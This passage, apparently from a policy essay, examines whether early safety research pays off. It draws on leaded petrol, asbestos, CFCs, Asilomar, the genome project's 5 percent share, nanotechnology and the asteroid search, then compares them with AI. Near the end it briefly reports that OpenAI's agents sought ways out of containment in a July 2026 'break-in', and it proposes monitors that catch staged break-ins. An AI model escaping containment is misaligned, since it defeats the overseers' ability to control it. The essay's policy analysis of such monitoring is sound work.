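| Years from first warning to that date | 73 | 101 | 13 |

The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* distinguishes harms that people sometimes could not have foreseen from harms that occurred when authorities ignored "loud and late" warnings. Although research can uncover a danger nobody suspects, it can't make a government enforce its rules.

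CFCs are the best example of research making a difference, and the research cost very little. Rowland needed freedom to change the subject of his grant more than he needed a larger one. He also relied on other people's work, including Lovelock's measurements and laboratory studies of chlorine. A bigger budget for atmospheric chemistry in the 1950s might have led someone to ask sooner what CFCs do in the atmosphere. More of the tests manufacturers already ran would not have revealed the danger, because CFCs are harmless to breathe in small amounts and do their damage in the ozone layer, 25 kilometres up.

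A small amount of early funding for asbestos research would have done more good than a large amount later. The 1930 study covered a few hundred people, and mining had begun early enough that a similar study could have found asbestosis by about 1910. More funding could not have shortened the 40 years that mesothelioma takes to develop, but investigators might have noticed the disease before 1960 if they had kept track of former workers. After 1931, Britain mainly needed inspectors who were willing to prosecute, and after 1964 it needed a government willing to ban a profitable material.

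Leaded petrol is a stronger case for a large public budget, since a government committee asked for long-term studies and didn't get them. Scientists in the 1920s couldn't have done everything Patterson and Needleman did later, because they had no way to measure small amounts of lead without contaminating the sample. But by 1943 two American doctors had found lasting brain damage in children who seemed to have recovered from lead poisoning. The government could then have paid researchers to look for milder damage in other children, perhaps decades before Needleman's 1979 study.

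Research money would not have solved the problem of unpublished results. A few days before the 1925 conference, the US Department of Commerce finished a report showing that some two dozen other countries used alternatives to lead, mostly alcohol blends, but didn't release it. In 1933 government tests found that petrol with 20 percent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, and those results also stayed unpublished.

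More money from the manufacturers might have made things worse. Bengio and colleagues want a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. A similar rule for Ethyl in 1926 would have given Kehoe a larger laboratory and made his findings look better supported, but no more accurate. A company can pay for research that exposes its own product, as Turner Brothers did with Doll's study, but that study came out only because Doll was able to publish it against the directors' wishes.

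## Technologies that were studied early, and what history can prove

Companies were already selling leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs when scientists began to study the harm these products did. In the 1970s, molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments before the work had hurt anyone or produced anything to sell. Later, the US government funded early research on the social effects of genetics and the safety of nanotechnology, as well as a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

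### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus called SV40. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and many people had already received it by accident in early polio vaccine. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard of the plan from one of Berg's students, called to object. He feared the new DNA could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is grown in laboratories and also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be sure the work was safe, so he put it off.

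By 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop some kinds of recombinant DNA research (work that joins DNA from different organisms) until a conference could assess the hazards. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

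In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They knew too little to rank those risks with any confidence. Fredrickson (1991) points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the experiments they thought too risky were the ones that could have given them answers. On the last morning they agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards, with only four or five people voting against.

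Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), issued detailed rules in 1976. Laboratories had to follow one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. For some experiments they also had to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At first the rules bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress debated several bills but passed none.

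NIH began to relax the rules in December 1978. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) records that in July 1981 NIH exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies. By then most biologists thought they had overestimated the danger. Specialists at a 1977 meeting had concluded that this strain was very unlikely to become a germ that causes epidemics.

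Critics attacked the process from both sides. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had helped start the moratorium but wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. The group Science for the People told the conference that biologists couldn't regulate themselves wisely and that the public had to take part. The historian Susan Wright later argued that NIH relaxed the rules partly because of commercial and political pressure. The timing gives her argument some support, since NIH did not propose a programme to assess the risks until April 1979, after it had begun to relax the rules.

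Fredrickson thinks a fair judge of Asilomar should ignore both the disasters that never happened and the medical benefits that did, because nobody there could have foreseen either. That is the right way to judge the participants, but someone deciding how much to spend on early research needs to know how such efforts usually turn out, so it matters that this danger was probably small. The precautions were also fairly brief, with the moratorium lasting seven months and the strictest rules about two and a half years.

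### The genome project's 5 percent

In October 1988 Watson, who now led NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, told a press conference that some of its budget would pay for studying the project's effects on society. The project was a 15-year, roughly $3 billion effort to map and read human DNA. The impact research covered questions such as whether insurers would turn away people with risky genes.

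NIH at first set aside 3 percent of its Human Genome Project budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications. It raised the share to 5 percent in 1991, and a 1993 law made that the minimum. The Department of Energy, which also funded the project, had no such plan until Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that setting money aside would signal "whether you are really taken seriously or not". The department then committed 3 percent. The two agencies had spent about $76 million on this research by the end of fiscal year 1999. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that NIH's programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020.

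Dolan and colleagues credit this research with helping to bring about a 2008 law against genetic discrimination. It also informed a report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended patents on natural human genes. The research may deserve less credit than they give it, because laws have many causes and two of the three authors work at a centre the programme funds. But the research cost little, and before it began, lawmakers had hardly any literature to use on the social effects of a new technology.

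Its critics doubted that researchers could be independent of the project that paid them. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's advisory group, reported hearing Watson say he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned book on genetics and behaviour in 1996, and Andrews resigned in protest. Collins replied that the group was not a free-standing commission and that its autonomy had to be limited. After an outside review, the other members resigned too, and later advisory groups mostly helped to plan grants. Troy Duster, the sociologist who briefly replaced Andrews, asked why the split between gene mapping and the study of its consequences shouldn't be 50:50.

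A larger share of funding might not have filled the gaps in the programme's research. A review in 2000 found that the programme had funded very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses, though it existed to study legal and social questions. The law protected the size of its budget, but NIH still decided how to spend it.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses materials with features a few billionths of a metre across, which can behave differently from the same substances in bulk. The US government has coordinated its spending on nanotechnology since 2001. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget*, this spending came to almost $18 billion by 2012, including nearly $650 million since 2005 for research on health, safety and the environment. That is 3.6 percent of the total, but the share since 2005 must be higher, because the $18 billion also covers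 the four years before that.

Critics disputed what counted as safety research. In 2006 Andrew Maynard, a physicist at a Washington think tank, calculated that only about $11 million of the $38.5 million the government reported spending on safety research in one year went to projects highly relevant to risk. The National Research Council complained in 2008 that many projects on the government's list were mainly about developing uses for the materials. Responsibility was also unclear. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, noted that eight agencies had safety budgets for 2010 but only four had specific research priorities.

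The research found at least one danger early. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected mice with carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. Long ones caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. Manufacturers could use this result to choose safer shapes before many workers had breathed the dust. The lack of a nanotechnology disaster since then doesn't by itself show that the safety budget was well spent, because most of the materials may be harmless and some diseases take decades to appear.

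### Dangerous asteroids

Asteroids are not a technology, but the search for them is a rare example of safety research with a numerical target. In 1998 NASA agreed with Congress to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which could do damage worldwide. It had met that goal by 2011, according to Astronomy's *NASA space telescope finds fewer mid-size range asteroids near Earth* (2011). A 2005 law told it to find 90 percent of those more than 140 metres wide by 2020, and it missed that target by a long way. The counts come from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025):

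| | Over 1 kilometre | Over 140 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 874 | 11,373 |
| Estimated number still to find | 50 | 14,000 |
| Share found | 95% | 45% |

In 2014, NASA's inspector general found that the search for near-Earth asteroids was still slow after its funding had risen tenfold in five years, and blamed too few staff and poor organisation (Physics Today, *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids*, 2014). NASA was finding about 500 of the smaller class a year, mostly with ground-based telescopes, and at that rate would need another 23 years to reach 90 percent.

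Even so, the search has made the danger look smaller. Its 2011 results cut the estimated number of mid-sized asteroids from 35,000 to 19,500. NASA has shown that it can push an asteroid off course, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that nobody has a system ready to do so in an emergency.

### The cases that nobody remembers

Leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs are weak evidence for the value of early research in general, because writers chose these examples for the harm they caused. Every case in the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* involved a warning that authorities ignored or acted on too late. Historians have little reason to write about products that nobody studied and that turned out to be harmless.

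In an invented example, companies launch 1,000 new products without safety research, and 20 of them do great harm. A historian writes a book about those 20, so every product in the book was dangerous, though only 2 percent of all the products were. If a study costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm in each bad case, studying all 1,000 products costs $10 billion and saves $20 billion. If only five products are harmful, the same studies save $5 billion, half of what they cost. The historian can use the cases in the book to estimate the $1 billion, but cannot tell from them whether 20 or five of every 1,000 products are harmful.

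The early cases have a different weakness. When people take precautions and nothing goes wrong, the precautions may have worked or there may have been no danger. Nobody knows, for example, whether the rules of 1976 prevented an epidemic.

Histories like these can show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Robert Kehoe's work for the lead industry proves that research paid for by a manufacturer can mislead governments for decades, and Sherwood Rowland's work on CFCs proves that a cheap study can reveal a worldwide danger.

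### A count of false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the missing cases. Industry representatives had not supplied a suitable example of needless precaution for the first volume, so for the second, published in 2013, the two searched the literature and interviewed experts. The result is Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government regulated a danger that was trivial or didn't exist. They accepted a case only if officials had taken regulatory action and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Their list of cases adds up as follows:

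| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Officials never regulated it | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 |
| A genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, extra planting to guard against a maize disease that did little damage the next year, and the swine flu campaign of 1976. In the last case, a soldier in New Jersey died of a new strain of influenza, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but a rare nerve disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and officials stopped the campaign.

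Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had objected that the method in an earlier version of the study labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a disputed statistical link as proof of cause. Such criteria could hide even a large number of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently and published the whole list so that others could check it.

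The definition also suits a debate about regulation better than one about research, because a warning that officials ignored, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, can still use up research money. If all 11 unregulated cases and all 32 uncertain ones turned out to be harmless, there would be 47 false alarms among the 88 cases instead of four. Some of those dangers were probably real, so 47 is too high, but the list leaves a wide range of possible totals. It also isn't a random sample of warnings, since most of the cases came from a few writers who opposed what they saw as excessive regulation.

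The swine flu case is a better argument against acting hastily than against doing research. The expensive part was vaccinating 40 million people. Before the campaign began, a British team gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. One government adviser wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. A false alarm that leads only to more research wastes a research budget, which is usually a small loss compared with a mistaken ban or mass vaccination.

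### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so many factories, jobs and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. GM could fairly easily have chosen a fuel additive other than lead in 1921. Fifty years later, removing lead meant changing refineries and new cars across the country.

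Early research may study the wrong problem, but late research may find the right one only when it is too expensive to fix. Suppose a technology will do $60 billion of damage unless a fault is corrected. Early research has a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, which would then cost $1 billion to correct, so it is worth $5.9 billion on average. Late research has an 80 percent chance, but the correction would cost $50 billion, so it is worth $8 billion. Waiting is better here, but if the late correction cost $55 billion, late research would be worth only $4 billion, less than early research.

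Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He wanted people to prefer technologies they could change cheaply, and to watch for mistakes and correct them quickly. This is a reason for research funders to start with questions that don't depend on the technology's final form, such as where CFCs go after their release or what happens to people who have worked with asbestos. Studies of a particular design have to wait until there is something to test, but they should be funded before the design is widely used, so funders need to be able to expand a small programme quickly.

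AI fits only part of this pattern. A company can withdraw a faulty model in a day, whereas asbestos stays in walls for decades. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and companies that have borrowed heavily to build data centres will resist rules that leave those centres idle. Dario Amodei's argument that safety research on the weak models of 2023 would have taught people little illustrates the first half of the dilemma. Fast AI progress makes the second half worse, because only a year or two may pass between the first useful experiments and widespread use.

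### Asilomar and AI

AI researchers have deliberately copied Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at the same site, where participants drew up 23 principles, including one against developers cutting corners on safety to win a race. In its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, the institute also argued that society had held back other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning.

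If Berg was right about Asilomar, AI researchers may have tried too late. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. In 1975 most of the leading researchers worked at universities, and NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce its rules by withholding grants. No single funder has that power over AI companies. Far more of their employees signed the July 2026 letter about pacing than there were people at Asilomar, but they could not stop their employers' research by agreeing among themselves.

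AI is also harder to contain than recombinant DNA was. Biologists could weaken *E. coli* and test whether it survived, and the bacteria did not look for ways out, whereas OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Years of laboratory work reassured biologists about recombinant DNA, but recent experience has made many AI researchers more worried.

That has not been true of every fear about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. NIH relaxed its rules in a similar way. People who cite only the July break-in leave out AI warnings like this one that came to little.

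Some scholars reject the comparisons. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut thinks Asilomar is a bad model for governing any new technology, because scientists decided which risks mattered before the public could say what worried it. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to comparing AI risk with asteroid risk. They argued in a 2024 essay that astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact from physics and the record of past collisions, but nobody has a comparable theory or record for human extinction by AI. This is a strong objection to borrowing the asteroid programme's precise probabilities, but a weaker one to borrowing its method, since NASA reduced its uncertainty by searching for asteroids.

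### Whether to set a percentage

The genome project's 5 percent is the best precedent for a fixed share, and other governments followed it. The Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001, and Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have set aside 2 to 5 percent. Nobody seems to have derived these figures from the value of the research. NHGRI (2014), the NIH institute that runs the American programme, quotes the programme's director, Jean McEwen, as saying it began "almost as an afterthought". Funders who later copied the number were following custom, so their agreement is not evidence that 5 percent is right for AI, or that the one-third share proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues is too high.

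A legal minimum gave researchers steady money for three decades, and the budget grew with the science without a new argument every year. But the effect of a percentage minimum depends on what it applies to. Five percent of what the US government was spending on AI research by 2024 would be nearly $150 million a year, almost as much as the world's technical safety researchers cost in 2025. A 5 percent minimum on Anthropic's research compute would have changed nothing in the week the company measured, because safety work already had 6 percent.

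The nanotechnology dispute shows that a rule would also need an outside body to decide what counts, and the genome programme shows that someone other than the project's managers should choose the questions. Lawmakers could instead follow the example of the asteroid search and set a target for results, such as a monitoring system that catches 90 percent of the break-ins that outside testers stage. Congress could tell, without auditing any grants, that NASA had missed its 2020 deadline. However, astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have yet to find, while a monitor that passed such a test could still miss an attack the testers had not imagined.
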